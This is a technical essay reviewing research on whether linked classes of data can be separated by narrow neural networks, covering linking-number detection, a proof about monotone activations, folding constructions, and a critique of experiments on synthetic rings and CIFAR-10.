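One class might form a ladder-shaped graph of 20 squares in a row, with a large ring from the other class passing through one square. The ladder's outline has 42 edges and links with the ring. But a spanning tree made of one rail and all the rungs leaves out the 20 edges of the other rail. Each of these closes a square, so all 20 basis cycles have length 4. Breadth-first search, which Ren and Lim use to build the forest, can produce this tree if it starts at a corner. With a minimum length of 30, which Ren and Lim used for photographs, the algorithm then discards all 20 cycles and reports no link.

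A different spanning tree might give a basis cycle long enough to keep, and the algorithm could then find the link. Repeating the search with different trees would reduce the risk of missing links but would not restore the guarantee.

### Nearly touching curves

The Gauss formula divides by the cube of the distance between two points, so its value changes sharply where the curves almost touch. Suppose two long strands cross at right angles with a small gap between them, and we evaluate the formula at points spaced ten gap-widths apart. The crossing's true contribution to the integral is about 0.5. If one point on each strand lies exactly at the crossing, that pair alone contributes 10²/4π, or about 8, and two unlinked curves would appear to have a linking number of 7 or 8. If the points lie evenly on either side of the crossing, the total is about 0.13. Once the spacing is a little more than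 three times the gap, errors can exceed 0.5, which is enough to change the rounded result.

Ren and Lim saw similar errors when they followed a Hopf link through a ReLU network of width 3. The linking number was −1 at the input. At the first two layers the integral gave 0.50 and 0.18, while the smallest distance between the classes fell from 0.83 to 0.06 and then to 0.00. They identify the fractions as artefacts of curves that touch or nearly touch. The detection algorithm would have rounded 0.18 to 0 and reported the classes as unlinked, so the unrounded values and the smallest distance between the loops are worth recording.

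For polygons there is an exact alternative. The directions between two straight edges fill a four-sided patch on the unit sphere, and two spherical triangles make up the patch. If a, b and c are unit vectors pointing to a triangle's corners, its signed area A satisfies

tan(A/2) = a · (b × c) / (1 + a · b + b · c + c · a)

Adding these areas over all pairs of edges and dividing by 4π gives the linking number. *Efficient computation of Linking number with certification* (Bertolazzi, Ghiloni and Specogna, 2019) does this without computing any angles. It represents each angle as an arrow in the plane, multiplies the arrows together and counts the full turns. The program also tracks rounding errors, so it can guarantee that the integer it returns is correct.

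The integer is exact for the polygons, but the polygons may not follow the class accurately. If two strands are closer together than neighbouring sample points, a straight edge can pass on the wrong side of the other strand. If we can slide each polygon onto its curve by moving every point less than h, and the curves are more than 2h apart, then the polygons never touch each other during the slide, so they have the same linking number as the curves.

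### Using only persistent loops

Persistent homology could help avoid several of these errors by limiting the linking number computation to loops that surround real holes, at scales where the two classes remain apart. The method below is reasoned from the definitions, and Ren and Lim did not test it on classifiers.

Edelsbrunner and Zomorodian's work on molecules provides a precedent. They place a ball around each atom, let the balls grow, and compute linking numbers at every stage. They pair two loops only while both exist, between birth and death, and only if the loops lie in different connected components. In one test, on 100 points along two linked circles, the process produced 1,653 basis cycles. Only one pair existed at the same time in different components, and that pair was linked.

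For two classes in a layer of width 3, the procedure could be as follows.

1. Find the smallest distance g between a point of one class and a point of the other.
2. Choose a scale r below g and place a ball of radius r/2 around every point. The balls of one class cannot touch those of the other.
3. Compute each class's holes at this scale, using alpha complexes. An alpha complex joins points whose balls meet, subject to a rule that keeps the number of simplices small. *Measuring Shape with Topology* (2010) describes it as homotopy equivalent to the union of the balls, which means that it has the same holes.
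4. Extract one loop for each degree-1 bar that contains r.
5. Compute the linking number of every pair of loops, one from each class, with the exact formula.

For the fourth step, *Persistent 1-Cycles* (2018) presents a program that extracted 50 loops from a cloud of 10,000 points in 0.3 seconds on an ordinary laptop. *Volume Optimal Cycle* (2017) describes a way to find the tightest loop around a hole.

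The second step makes the linking numbers reliable. If one class's complex fills in a loop, the filling lies inside that class's balls, which no loop of the other class can enter, so the linking number is 0. Small loops in a solid region therefore cannot produce false links, and loops need not be discarded by length. Most programs compute holes modulo 2, so different choices of loop can change the individual linking numbers, but not whether at least one is nonzero. With Vietoris–Rips complexes, whose triangles extend slightly beyond the balls, the same argument works if r is below about 0.93g.

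In the example with two shifted grids, the closest points of different classes are 0.87 apart, while neighbouring points within a class are 1 apart. Below r = 0.87 neither class has any edges, so there are no loops and the procedure returns no link. The two circles of the Hopf link are 1 apart at their closest, so any sample with neighbouring points less than 1 apart has a suitable range of scales. Seven evenly spaced points per circle are enough, since neighbouring points are then 0.87 apart.

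Real classes will often fail this test. A single airplane point among the bird points can make g almost zero, leaving no scale at which either class has a loop. One could remove a small fraction of points before computing g, but the result would apply only to the remaining points, and the computation would need to be repeated with different fractions to check it. If no reasonable fraction leaves a usable scale, we cannot tell from the sample whether the classes are linked or overlap.

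## What linking implies about a classifier

Some networks cannot change a linking number, so they can never separate classes that start out linked. Suppose two classes in d dimensions each contain a closed shape, and the two shapes have a nonzero linking number. Ren and Lim prove that a feedforward network cannot make these classes linearly separable, however many layers it has, if no layer is wider than d, every activation is continuous and monotone, and no skip connection adds a layer's input back to its output.

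For two interlocked rings, d is 3. The theorem also applies to solid tori, because any plane that separated the tori would separate their core circles.

The theorem applies from any layer of a trained network onward, since the remaining layers are themselves a network. Suppose two classes are linked at a layer of width 3, and all later layers have at most three units, monotone activations and no skip connections. Then the readout must misclassify part of at least one class. If even one later layer has width 4, misclassification is no longer guaranteed. The same conditions are needed for the claim in Ren and Lim's lay summary for the conference that a plain network can never pull two interlocking rings apart.

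### The proof

If a network of this kind separates M and N, their images must stay disjoint at every layer, because later layers cannot separate points that have merged. The proof tracks the linking number of these images through the network.

1. Separable classes have linking number 0. The first section's argument for curves also works in d dimensions, since each class can shrink to a point on its own side of the hyperplane. The network therefore has to turn a nonzero linking number into 0.
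2. Multiplying by an invertible matrix and adding a constant preserves the linking number up to sign. This operation is a homeomorphism of the whole space. A mirror reflection can turn 1 into −1, but nothing of this kind can turn 1 into 0.
3. A monotone activation σ also preserves it up to sign. Move every point x of both classes in a straight line towards σ(x), so that at time t it is at (1 − t)x + tσ(x). A point x of M and a point y of N differ in some coordinate, say xᵢ < yᵢ. If σ never decreases, then σ(xᵢ) ≤ σ(yᵢ), so x stays strictly below y in that coordinate until t = 1. The two points can meet only at t = 1, and we have already assumed that they don't. The motion is therefore a link homotopy, which leaves the linking number unchanged. An activation that never increases is the negative of one that never decreases, so it can only add a change of sign.
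4. A matrix that is not invertible makes linked classes touch, as the previous section showed for projections. A shorter proof uses a direction v that the matrix maps to zero. Sliding N along v does not change its image, so if the images of M and N were disjoint, N could slide any distance without touching M. Far enough away, a hyperplane separates N from M, so their linking number would be 0, which contradicts the assumption that it is not.

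Every layer consists of these operations, so the two images keep their nonzero linking number as long as they stay disjoint. By the first step, no hyperplane then separates them.

The fourth step covers layers narrower than d and also a two-class readout, which reduces each representation to the difference between its two class scores. If the classes are still linked at the readout, at least one point of M gets the same score difference as some point of N.

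The third step fails for a fold such as the absolute value. Under ReLU, points that start at −2 and 1 never meet, because the first moves to 0 and the second stays at 1. Under the absolute value, the second point still stays at 1, but the first moves from −2 to 2 and passes through it at t = 3/4, so the points meet even though they end at different positions.

The same steps show that these networks cannot create a link either. If the linking number of two classes is 0 at one layer and the classes stay disjoint, it is still 0 at the next. So if the size of a measured linking number changes in a narrow monotone network while the classes remain well apart, the measurement is wrong.

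### Earlier and parallel results

The theorem also applies when one class completely surrounds another. In d dimensions, a point and a hollow sphere around it have a linking number because their dimensions, 0 and d − 1, add up to d − 1, and that number is 1 or −1. The disc and ring in *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* are the case d = 2.

Before the linking theorem existed, Hajij and Istvan (2020) considered the case of one class surrounding another in *A Topological Framework for Deep Learning*. They start from Urysohn's lemma, which guarantees that if two closed sets do not meet, some continuous function is 0 on one and 1 on the other. A map that separates two disjoint classes therefore always exists, even if the classes are linked. The lemma does not establish whether a particular architecture can compute such a map.

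The impossibility result concerns networks whose first layer is narrower than the input. One class is a ball of radius 0.9, and the other is a shell around it from radius 1 to radius 2. The first layer's matrix maps some direction to zero, and a line through the centre in that direction meets both classes. The layer sends the whole line to one point, so the classes overlap from then on.

This argument does not cover a first layer as wide as the input. Hajij and Istvan trained a network with layers of width 7, 7, 7, 3 and 2 on two linked tori in three dimensions, and the network unlinked them. They state, but do not prove, that a network cannot do this without going to a higher dimension. The linking theorem confirms their statement for monotone feedforward networks, but the statement is false for networks that can fold.

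Yang proved the obstruction in 2025 using the topological degree, the count of directions that also defines the linking number. Yang moves points along solutions of the differential equation dx/dt = ReLU(x) − x instead of along straight lines. Positive coordinates stay still and negative ones decay towards zero. Solutions of this equation never cross, so two classes can touch only in the limit, when each point x reaches ReLU(x).

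Yang's definition requires that moving for time t₁ and then for time t₂ have the same effect as moving for time t₁ + t₂. The homotopy in the proof does not satisfy this exactly, because it compresses infinite time into the interval from 0 to 1. The conclusion still holds, because the argument only requires that the points not meet before the end of the interval. Ren and Lim's argument, which uses straight lines, is simpler and covers every continuous monotone activation.

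Both works deduce that networks no wider than their d inputs cannot approximate every continuous function everywhere. Yang's example is a function that is 0 at the centre of a ball and 2δ on its surface. The network gives some point on the surface the same output as the centre, so its error is at least δ at one of these two points.

### Folding the Hopf link

A network of width 3 can separate the interlocked rings if it can fold. Ren and Lim give a construction that uses only absolute values and shifts. One ring is X(t) = (cos t, sin t, 0), and the other is Y(s) = (0, 1 + cos s, sin s).

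| Operation | X becomes | Y becomes | Linking number | Does a plane separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (cos t, sin t, 0) | (0, 1 + cos s, sin s) | 1 or −1 | No |
| Fold y | (cos t, \|sin t\|, 0) | (0, 1 + cos s, sin s) | 0 | No |
| Replace y with 1 − y, then fold x and y | (\|cos t\|, 1 − \|sin t\|, 0) | (0, \|cos s\|, sin s) | 0 | No |
| Fold z | (\|cos t\|, 1 − \|sin t\|, 0) | (0, \|cos s\|, \|sin s\|) | 0 | Yes |

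The first fold already unlinks the rings. It lays one half of X on top of the other, so X now runs along a half circle and back. X passes through the disc inside Y at (0, 1, 0) on the way out and through the same point in the opposite direction on the way back, so the two passages cancel.

No plane separates the rings yet, because X contains (0, 1, 0), the centre of Y, and any plane with all of Y on one side has Y's centre on that side too. After the next folds, X contains the origin, which lies midway between the points (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1) of Y, so still no plane separates the rings.

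After the last fold, the plane y + z − x = 1/2 separates the rings. On X, y + z − x equals 1 − |sin t| − |cos t|, which is at most 0 because |sin t| + |cos t| is at least 1. On Y, it equals |cos s| + |sin s|, which is at least 1.

By this stage, each ring has collapsed onto a quarter circle that it traces four times. The collapse merges only points with the same label, so it does not harm classification.

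### Networks that can fold

A residual block outputs its input plus a correction computed by a small subnetwork. With the correction 2·ReLU(−x), the block computes the absolute value exactly:

|x| = x + 2·ReLU(−x)

The expression x + 2·ReLU(−x) equals |x|. For x = −3 it gives −3 + 6 = 3, and for x = 2 it gives 2 + 0 = 2. Two residual blocks of width 3 are enough to separate the Hopf link. The first replaces y with y + 2·ReLU(−y), which is |y|. The second replaces x and z with their absolute values and y with y − 1 + 2·ReLU(1 − y), which is |y − 1|.

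GELU and Swish, two activation functions common in recent models, can fold data without a skip connection because they are not monotone. GELU multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. As x increases, its output falls to about −0.17 at x = −0.75 and then rises, so inputs on either side of the minimum can give the same output. For instance, −0.5 and −1.05 both give about −0.154. Swish has a similar dip near −1.28. These dips are shallow, so the network has to shift and scale the data to fit into a dip and then magnify the result.

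An attention layer can fold as well. It replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over all tokens, and the weights depend on the tokens themselves. Ren and Lim feed in a coordinate x as a sequence of two tokens and add a position label of 0 to the first and 1 to the second. The layer then averages the values x and x + 1. With the weights they choose, the second token's output works out as

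x + 1 − 1/(1 + e^−(25x + 3.5))

As x increases, the average shifts from x + 1 to x, and the output drops. At x = −0.2, −0.1, 0 and 0.1 the outputs are 0.62, 0.17, 0.03 and 0.10, which form a rough V. To the left of about −0.27 the function slopes upward again, so the data must first be scaled to fit near the V.

This construction shows that attention alone can fold a coordinate, but not that trained transformers use it this way. Standard transformers have other ways to fold, since they also have skip connections and many use GELU or Swish.

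### One extra unit

As the first section noted, width d + 1 also removes the obstruction, even for plain ReLU networks. For example, if the disc has radius 1/3 and the ring runs from radius 2/3 to 1, a ReLU network with two hidden layers of width 3 separates them as follows.

1. The first layer computes ReLU(x), ReLU(−x) and y + 1. The last of these is never negative, so ReLU does not change it.
2. The second layer adds the first two numbers to get |x|, and computes ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y) from the third.
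3. The readout adds all three numbers, which gives |x| + |y|.

This sum is at most 0.47 on the disc and at least 0.67 on the ring. The extra unit lets the network keep y while it computes |x|. At width 2, the network would have to discard information it still needs.

The network never moves the disc out of the ring, so in a wide network there may be no unlinking to observe layer by layer.

### Flows and neural ODEs

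A neural ODE replaces a stack of layers with a differential equation, dh/dt = f(h, t). The input is the starting point h(0), and the representation is the solution at a fixed later time. Two different solutions can't be at the same place at the same time, because they would then coincide at all times. Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019), in *Augmented Neural ODEs*, conclude that the map from inputs to representations is a homeomorphism. The map therefore preserves linking numbers up to sign and can't merge two pieces of a class or close a hole.

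On a line, for example, a neural ODE cannot send −1 to 1 and 1 to −1, because the two paths would have to cross. A residual network can be viewed as a neural ODE solved in coarse steps, but it can swap the two points because each block moves a point in a single jump.

The size of the jump determines whether a block can fold. The block x + c·ReLU(−x) has slope 1 for positive x and 1 − c for negative x. It is increasing and invertible if c is below 1, equals ReLU if c = 1, and folds if c is above 1. *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) proves a general version of the first case. If the correction changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs, with L below 1, then the block's outputs are at least 1 − L times as far apart as the inputs. The correction that produces the absolute value, 2·ReLU(−x), has L = 2.

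| Architecture, with no layer wider than d | Can it merge pieces and close holes? | Can it unlink two classes? |
|---|---|---|
| Neural ODEs, normalising flows and other invertible networks | No | No |
| Feedforward networks with ReLU, tanh or other monotone activations | Yes | No |
| Feedforward networks with GELU or Swish | Yes | Yes |
| Residual networks with ReLU | Yes | Yes |
| Attention without skip connections | Yes | Yes |

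Dupont and colleagues also trained neural ODEs on a disc surrounded by a ring. Training was difficult, but the networks eventually fitted the data fairly well. The training points were separate, so the flow could push the inner points out through gaps in the ring. Solving the equations came to take a lot of computation, and the networks generalised poorly. When the researchers left wedges of the plane out of the training set, the loss there stayed high.

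Adding extra coordinates, initially set to zero, let the flow lift the disc out of the ring, and the loss on the missing wedges fell almost to zero.

### Training on linked rings

Ren and Lim tested the theorem on 6,000 points from two thickened, interlocked rings, holding out 1,200. They trained networks of width 3 at twelve depths between 3 and 20 layers, with 30 random starts for each depth and activation. The table gives held-out accuracy as a percentage.

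| Layers | ReLU, mean | ReLU, best | GELU, mean | GELU, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.3 | 92.8 | 89.3 | 92.9 |
| 5 | 77.1 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| 8 | 63.1 | 92.6 | 91.1 | 100.0 |
| 12 | 57.7 | 91.6 | 91.2 | 100.0 |
| 16 | 53.5 | 91.4 | 72.8 | 92.6 |
| 20 | 50.3 | 54.4 | 52.8 | 90.1 |

No plain ReLU network exceeded 92.8% at any depth, while some GELU networks reached 100%. At every depth from 3 to 8, the best residual ReLU run reached 100%, and the mean was between 96.6% and 98.5%. Plain ReLU networks in the same comparison never exceeded 92.3%. The comparison slightly favours the residual networks, because each block contains a two-layer subnetwork and so has more weights than a plain layer.

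To see how the networks did this, Ren and Lim followed 200 points per class through the best five-layer network of each kind, including the ReLU network whose fractional linking numbers the previous section described. At each layer, they computed the linking number of the classes and the smallest distance between them. The table gives the distances.

| Network | Input | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
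|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GELU | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 1.01 | 1.32 | 1.41 |
| ReLU with skip connections | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 1.05 | 2.21 | 3.04 | 3.73 |

In both networks that can fold, the linking number was 0 from layer 0 onward and the classes remained apart, so these networks unlinked them. Later layers moved the classes further apart, though part of the added distance may come from layers that enlarge the whole cloud. The ReLU network pushed the classes into each other, which the theorem allows. It could also have kept them apart and linked, but a readout would then have failed because of the linking instead of the overlap.

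The small residual network from the second section, which learned to separate a disc from a ring, had three blocks of width 2. The correction in its first block closely resembled 2·ReLU(−x), and several other random starts led to similar folds. Gradient descent can therefore find the fold the theory describes, at least in this small case.

### Why the theorem does not predict 92.8%

On their conference slides, Ren and Lim present the result that ReLU "stalls at 93% at any depth" as confirmation of the theory. But the theorem only rules out perfect separation of the complete rings. It does not specify how many points a network must misclassify.

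A small network built by hand shows how little linking restricts accuracy. Take the horizontal ring centred at the origin and the upright ring centred at (1, 0, 0), each a tube of radius 0.15. Give the network one hidden layer with three units:

- ReLU(z − 0.15)
- ReLU(−z − 0.15)
- ReLU(x − 1.15)

If the network predicts "upright" whenever their sum is positive, it classifies the whole horizontal ring correctly, because the sum is 0 there. It misclassifies only the part of the upright ring that passes through the middle of the horizontal one, about 5% of the upright ring, and its overall accuracy is about 97.6%.

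With tubes of radius 0.05, the same design reaches about 99.2%, although the linking number is the same. The achievable accuracy depends on how much of the data lies where the rings pass through each other. (The trained networks faced rings with added oscillations, so their accuracies are not directly comparable with these.)

Kim, Min and Park (2023) prove in *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain* that, on a bounded region with three input coordinates and one output, ReLU networks of width 3 can approximate any target as closely as one likes on average. Such networks can therefore misclassify as small a share of two thickened rings as one likes. This is consistent with the linking theorem, which concerns the worst point, because a network can be wrong somewhere on every pair of linked rings and still be 99.99% accurate.

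Hernández and Zuazua (2024) prove in *Constructive Universal Approximation and Finite Sample Memorization by Narrow Deep ReLU Networks* that a ReLU network of width 2 can reach 100% accuracy on any finite sample of N distinct points with M labels, using 2N + 4M − 1 layers. For the experiment's 6,000 points and two labels, that is 12,007 layers.

The construction first projects all the points onto a line in a direction that keeps them distinct. This is possible because the set of points is finite, even though the complete rings must overlap on the line, by the theorem. The network then merges points of the same class a few at a time. Such a network would memorise its sample and probably misclassify many new points that fall between the sampled ones.

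A perfect score on a sample therefore does not prove that a network has unlinked two classes. The layer-by-layer measurements are better evidence because they show the classes separating.

### What training finds

The theorem concerns what a network can represent, and training may find a much worse solution. GELU networks can separate the rings, but most did not. Their mean accuracy at moderate depths was about 90%, below the best ReLU runs. At three layers, the best GELU network reached 92.9%, only 0.1 points above the best ReLU network. A network that remains near 92% on linked data may be unable to fold, or it may have failed to learn the fold.

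Optimisation also explains why ReLU networks got worse as they got deeper. Their mean accuracy fell from 84.3% to 50.3%, no better than guessing, even though adding layers does not make the linking obstruction stronger.

*Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (Lu, Karniadakis and Su, 2018) describes a likely reason. If all the units in one layer of a ReLU network output zero for every input, the network computes a constant. The gradients are then zero in that layer and all earlier ones, so training cannot make the network's output depend on its input.

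They calculate how often a given input reaches such a dead end before training starts. With zero constants and weights drawn symmetrically around zero, each unit outputs zero with probability 1/2, so all three units in a layer of width 3 output zero with probability 1/8. The chance that the signal dies somewhere is 1 − (7/8)² = 23% with two hidden layers and 1 − (7/8)¹⁹ = 92% with 19. A signal can die for one input and survive for another, so these figures are upper limits on how often the whole network starts out constant.

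Lu and colleagues also trained ReLU networks with ten layers of width 2 to compute |x|. A network with one hidden layer of width 2 can do this exactly, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but about 90% of the ten-layer networks collapsed to a constant. Linking did not cause these failures, since a function of one variable needs only width 2. Batch normalisation prevented the collapse, so a fairer test of the linking theorem in very deep networks would include it.

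### Linked spheres in higher dimensions

Ren and Lim repeated the experiment with pairs of linked spherical surfaces in five dimensions. They placed k separate copies of the pair on a grid and trained networks with five layers of width 5 from 100 random starts. The table gives the best test accuracy in per cent.

| Linked pairs, k | ReLU | ReLU with skip connections | GELU | Swish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
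| 1 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 97.0 |
| 2 | 98.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| 5 | 93.5 | 94.1 | 92.5 | 92.0 |
| 10 | 87.9 | 85.4 | 91.1 | 91.6 |
| 20 | 84.5 | 83.6 | 88.6 | 88.9 |
| 50 | 80.2 | 80.9 | 84.8 | 84.3 |

For a single pair, skip connections helped. Of the two nonmonotone activations, GELU did about as well as plain ReLU and Swish did worse. With ten or more pairs, both activations were 3 to 5 points ahead of plain ReLU. Skip connections gave no consistent benefit there, and at k = 10 and k = 20 the networks did better without them.

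This reversal doesn't follow from the theorem, which puts residual networks and GELU networks in the same category. Ren and Lim suggest that skip connections resolve a single entanglement but that many separate ones require nonmonotone activations. Their suggestion describes the results without explaining them, because a residual block can fold every coordinate just as a GELU layer can. Differences in training are at least as plausible a cause of the reversal.

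Accuracy also falls with k because more spheres require a more complicated boundary. Each class consists of k spheres scattered over a grid among the other class's spheres, and a network would have to draw a boundary around all of them even if every pair were unlinked. Ren and Lim report no control with the same number of unlinked pairs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of linking from the effect of adding spheres.

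They also suggest why ReLU loses less accuracy on one pair in five dimensions than on one pair in three. A network can misclassify points in a small region of size ε where the classes entangle. The share of the data in that region is proportional to ε³ in three dimensions and to ε⁵ in five, which is smaller by a factor of ε². The idea is reasonable, but they estimate ε ≈ 0.3 from the drop in error rate from about 10% to about 1%, so those two error rates cannot also test the explanation.

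In the last experiment, Ren and Lim varied the width of plain five-layer ReLU networks, which they trained from 15 random starts on ten linked pairs of three-dimensional spheres in seven dimensions. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Width | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 87.9 | 93.1 |
| 8 | 86.7 | 93.9 |
| 10 | 91.2 | 94.8 |
| 14 | 95.4 | 98.0 |
| 21 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| 28 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
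| 35 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| 49 | 99.7 | 99.9 |

The theorem rules out perfect separation at width 7 and no longer applies at width 8. Between those widths, mean accuracy fell by 1.2 points and the best run improved by 0.8, whereas one would expect a clear jump if linking were the main limit on accuracy. Accuracy rose gradually with width and levelled off at around 28 units, four times the input dimension. Wider networks have more weights and are less likely to collapse, and both factors probably contributed more to the improvement than removing the topological obstruction did.

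## Testing a linking result on real images

In the synthetic experiments, the rings and spheres were linked by construction. Ren and Lim tested whether linking also matters in real data using CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. They measured how consistently each pair of classes appears linked and compared this with how often trained networks confuse the two. Apparent linking and confusion tend to go together, but this could happen even if no two classes were actually linked.

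### How the study worked

The point clouds contain the images themselves, not representations from a hidden layer.

1. Make 20 altered copies of every training image by flipping it, shifting it a few pixels, and varying its brightness, contrast and saturation. With the originals, this gives 105,000 points per class.
2. Treat each image as a vector of 3,072 pixel values, and project all ten classes together onto their first three principal components.
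3. Run the linking algorithm described earlier on each pair of classes, joining points of the same class only if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours and they are no more than ε apart. Ignore loops with fewer than 30 edges.
4. Repeat the procedure 11 times with freshly altered copies. The share of runs in which two classes are linked is their linking consistency.

Of the 45 pairs of classes, 27 were linked in at least 70% of the runs, 8 in at most 30%, and 10 in between. Deer–dog, bird–cat and automobile–truck were each linked in 91% of the runs, and frog–ship in 18%.

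In a separate search for the smallest workable ε, a loop of 58 bird points and a loop of 40 deer points had linking number −1 at ε = 0.034. These loops are small compared with the whole data set, whose bounding box has a diagonal of 15.6. No edge is longer than 0.034, so the bird loop is less than 1 unit across.

Ren and Lim then trained convolutional networks with no layer wider than the 3,072-dimensional input, to match the width condition of their theorem. For the ten-class task they trained 42 networks, covering seven activations and three depths, each with and without skip connections.

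### What the networks did

Ren and Lim scored the confusion between birds and cats, for example, by adding the share of birds that a network labelled as cats to the share of cats that it labelled as birds. They ranked the 45 pairs of classes by confusion and by linking consistency. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged about 0.48 over the 42 networks. With ReLU, the strongly linked pairs had a mean confusion of 6.4%, compared with 2.1% for the weakly linked ones.

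They also trained eight-layer networks without skip connections on two classes at a time, using deer–dog as the linked pair and frog–ship as the unlinked control. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Activation | Monotone? | Deer–dog | Frog–ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | No | 90.8 | 97.9 |
| Mish | No | 90.8 | 97.7 |
| Swish | No | 90.1 | 97.8 |
| ReLU | Yes | 89.6 | 97.8 |
| Leaky ReLU | Yes | 89.6 | 97.7 |
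| ELU | Yes | 89.1 | 97.2 |
| SELU | Yes | 87.4 | 97.6 |

On the deer–dog pair, every nonmonotone activation beat every monotone one. The difference disappeared with skip connections, as the theory predicts, because residual networks can fold with any activation.

For birds and deer, Ren and Lim also sorted the 2,000 test images by their distance from one detected pair of linked loops. GELU led ReLU by 6.5 points on the images nearest the loops and by 0.8 points on the farthest.

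The paper describes all this evidence as correlational, and Ren and Lim call it "a suggestive real-data signal" in their conference slides. They are less careful in their lay summary, where they write that "we even find these tangles hiding in real photos".

### Simpler measures of similarity

To check whether linked classes are just classes whose images look alike, Ren and Lim ranked the pairs of classes by two pixel distances. Ignoring signs, confusion had a correlation of 0.41 with the average distance between images of the two classes and 0.36 with the smallest distance. They conclude that linking captures something that pixel distance does not.

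The margin is too small to support that. Even if the 45 pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.48 would run from about 0.2 to 0.7. A partial correlation, which measures how well linking tracks confusion after removing what distance already explains, would be a better test. If linking and average distance were correlated at 0.8, the partial correlation would be about 0.27, which is not statistically significant for 45 pairs.

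The two distances are also weak baselines. They use all 3,072 coordinates, whereas the links come from only three, so a fairer baseline would measure how much the classes overlap in those three coordinates. Another natural baseline would be the error of a linear classifier trained on each pair.

Another problem is that the correlation does not depend on whether a network can fold. In the deepest networks without skip connections, it was 0.44 for ReLU and 0.50 for both GELU and Mish. If linking were the obstacle, it should affect ReLU networks most. The strongly linked pairs seem to be hard for every network, as one would expect if their images simply look alike.

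### Forty-five pairs from ten classes

Each class belongs to nine pairs, so the pairs are not independent. If cats are hard to recognise and also lie in a crowded part of the projection, all nine cat pairs move up both rankings together. The reported p-values, all below 0.003, match what the standard formula gives for 45 independent pairs, so they overstate the evidence.

A Mantel test avoids this problem. It shuffles the names of the ten classes in one ranking and recomputes the correlation, repeating this many times to see how often a shuffled correlation is at least as high as the original. Shuffling whole classes keeps each class's nine pairs together.

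Whether the two classes in a pair are the same kind of object also matters. Of the 45 pairs, 21 consist of two animals or two vehicles, and 24 are mixed. All the pairs that Ren and Lim name as strongly linked are of the same kind, and nearly all those they name as weakly linked are mixed, such as cat–ship and deer–truck. Networks confuse cats with dogs more than cats with ships for many reasons, and Ren and Lim acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of topology from that of similarity in meaning.

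But meaning cannot account for every link. There are 27 strongly linked pairs and only 21 pairs of the same kind, so at least six of the strongly linked pairs are mixed. If linking matters, networks should confuse these pairs more often than other mixed pairs.

### Which threshold goes with which run

Ren and Lim used the same eleven thresholds for every pair: 0.11, 0.14 to 0.20 in steps of 0.01, 0.3, 1.0 and 30. The last threshold is almost twice the diagonal of the data, so it removes no edges. They also used eleven runs, but do not state how they matched the thresholds to the runs.

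The scores are consistent with one threshold per run. In that case, a pair's score would depend on the threshold at which linking begins, since a link found at one threshold should persist at higher ones.

| Linked at every threshold from | Runs | Linking consistency | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 10 of 11 | 91% | Strongly linked |
| 0.16 | 8 of 11 | 73% | Strongly linked |
| 0.2 | 4 of 11 | 36% | Ambiguous |
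| 0.3 | 3 of 11 | 27% | Weak or unlinked |
| 1.0 | 2 of 11 | 18% | Weak or unlinked |

If this reading is right, "consistency" is a misleading name. The scores measure how small ε can be before the link disappears, not how stable the link is at a fixed threshold, because each threshold was tried only once. That smallest ε depends on how densely the points are packed. Halving the density of a cloud in three dimensions widens the typical gap between points by 26%. That alone could raise the ε at which linking starts from 0.16 to just above 0.2, which would turn a strongly linked pair into a weakly linked one.

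However the scores are interpreted, the lowest among the 45 pairs was 18%, so every pair was linked in at least two runs, including frog–ship, the "unlinked" control. Every run used the same 5,000 photographs per class and changed only the altered copies, so a high score does not show that the link would appear with different photographs.

The bird–deer loops were linked at ε = 0.034, so they should have counted at all eleven thresholds, yet no pair scored above 91%. The altered copies differed between runs, which may explain the discrepancy. Extra edges may also change which loops the algorithm checks, so it can miss a link that is still in the graph.

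### Links between clouds without holes

As an earlier section showed, overlapping clouds can appear linked because their neighbour graphs contain loops that surround no hole. The minimum length of 30 edges is meant to remove these loops, but mathematical work on random graphs suggests that a length minimum is the wrong kind of filter.

*Detection of first homology via random geometric graphs in the thermodynamic regime* (Gorski, 2026) studies graphs that join random points on a shape whenever they are within a distance r of each other. Suppose r shrinks as the number of points grows, so that each point keeps roughly the same number of neighbours. Gorski proves that the graph will then almost certainly contain loops that surround no hole and are not sums of smaller loops. Their size is of order r|log r|, so they span more edges as the sample grows, and no fixed cutoff on the number of edges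 excludes them all.

If the points are dense enough for one connected component to spread over the whole shape, Gorski's method can still recover the true holes. It treats every loop of length up to a suitable multiple of r|log r| as trivial, along with every sum of such loops. Ren and Lim's filter instead sets a minimum length, so it keeps a long loop even when that loop is a sum of short ones. For example, it keeps a long loop through a solid cloud, which Gorski's method treats as trivial.

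Chance links are also common. Flapan and Kozai cite a proof that any six points in general position, all joined by straight edges, contain either one or three pairs of linked triangles. Six points can be divided into two triangles in ten ways, so if we label three points "bird" and three "deer" at random, the two triangles are linked with probability 10% or 30%.

The risk grows with the length of the loops. *The linking number and the writhe of uniform random walks and polygons* (Panagiotou, Millett and Lambropoulou, 2009) reports simulations in which the average size of the linking number of two random polygons in a cube grew in proportion to their number of edges. *Polymers with spatial or topological constraints* (2011) reports that the probability that two such polygons of N edges are linked approaches 1 as N grows, with the difference from 1 proportional to 1/N.

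Loops in a neighbour graph should link less readily than these polygons, but the algorithm needs only one linked pair. Ren and Lim estimate about 100 loops per class, so the algorithm checks about 10,000 pairs. If each pair had a one in 10,000 chance of linking by accident, it would find one false link on average.

### From three coordinates back to 3,072

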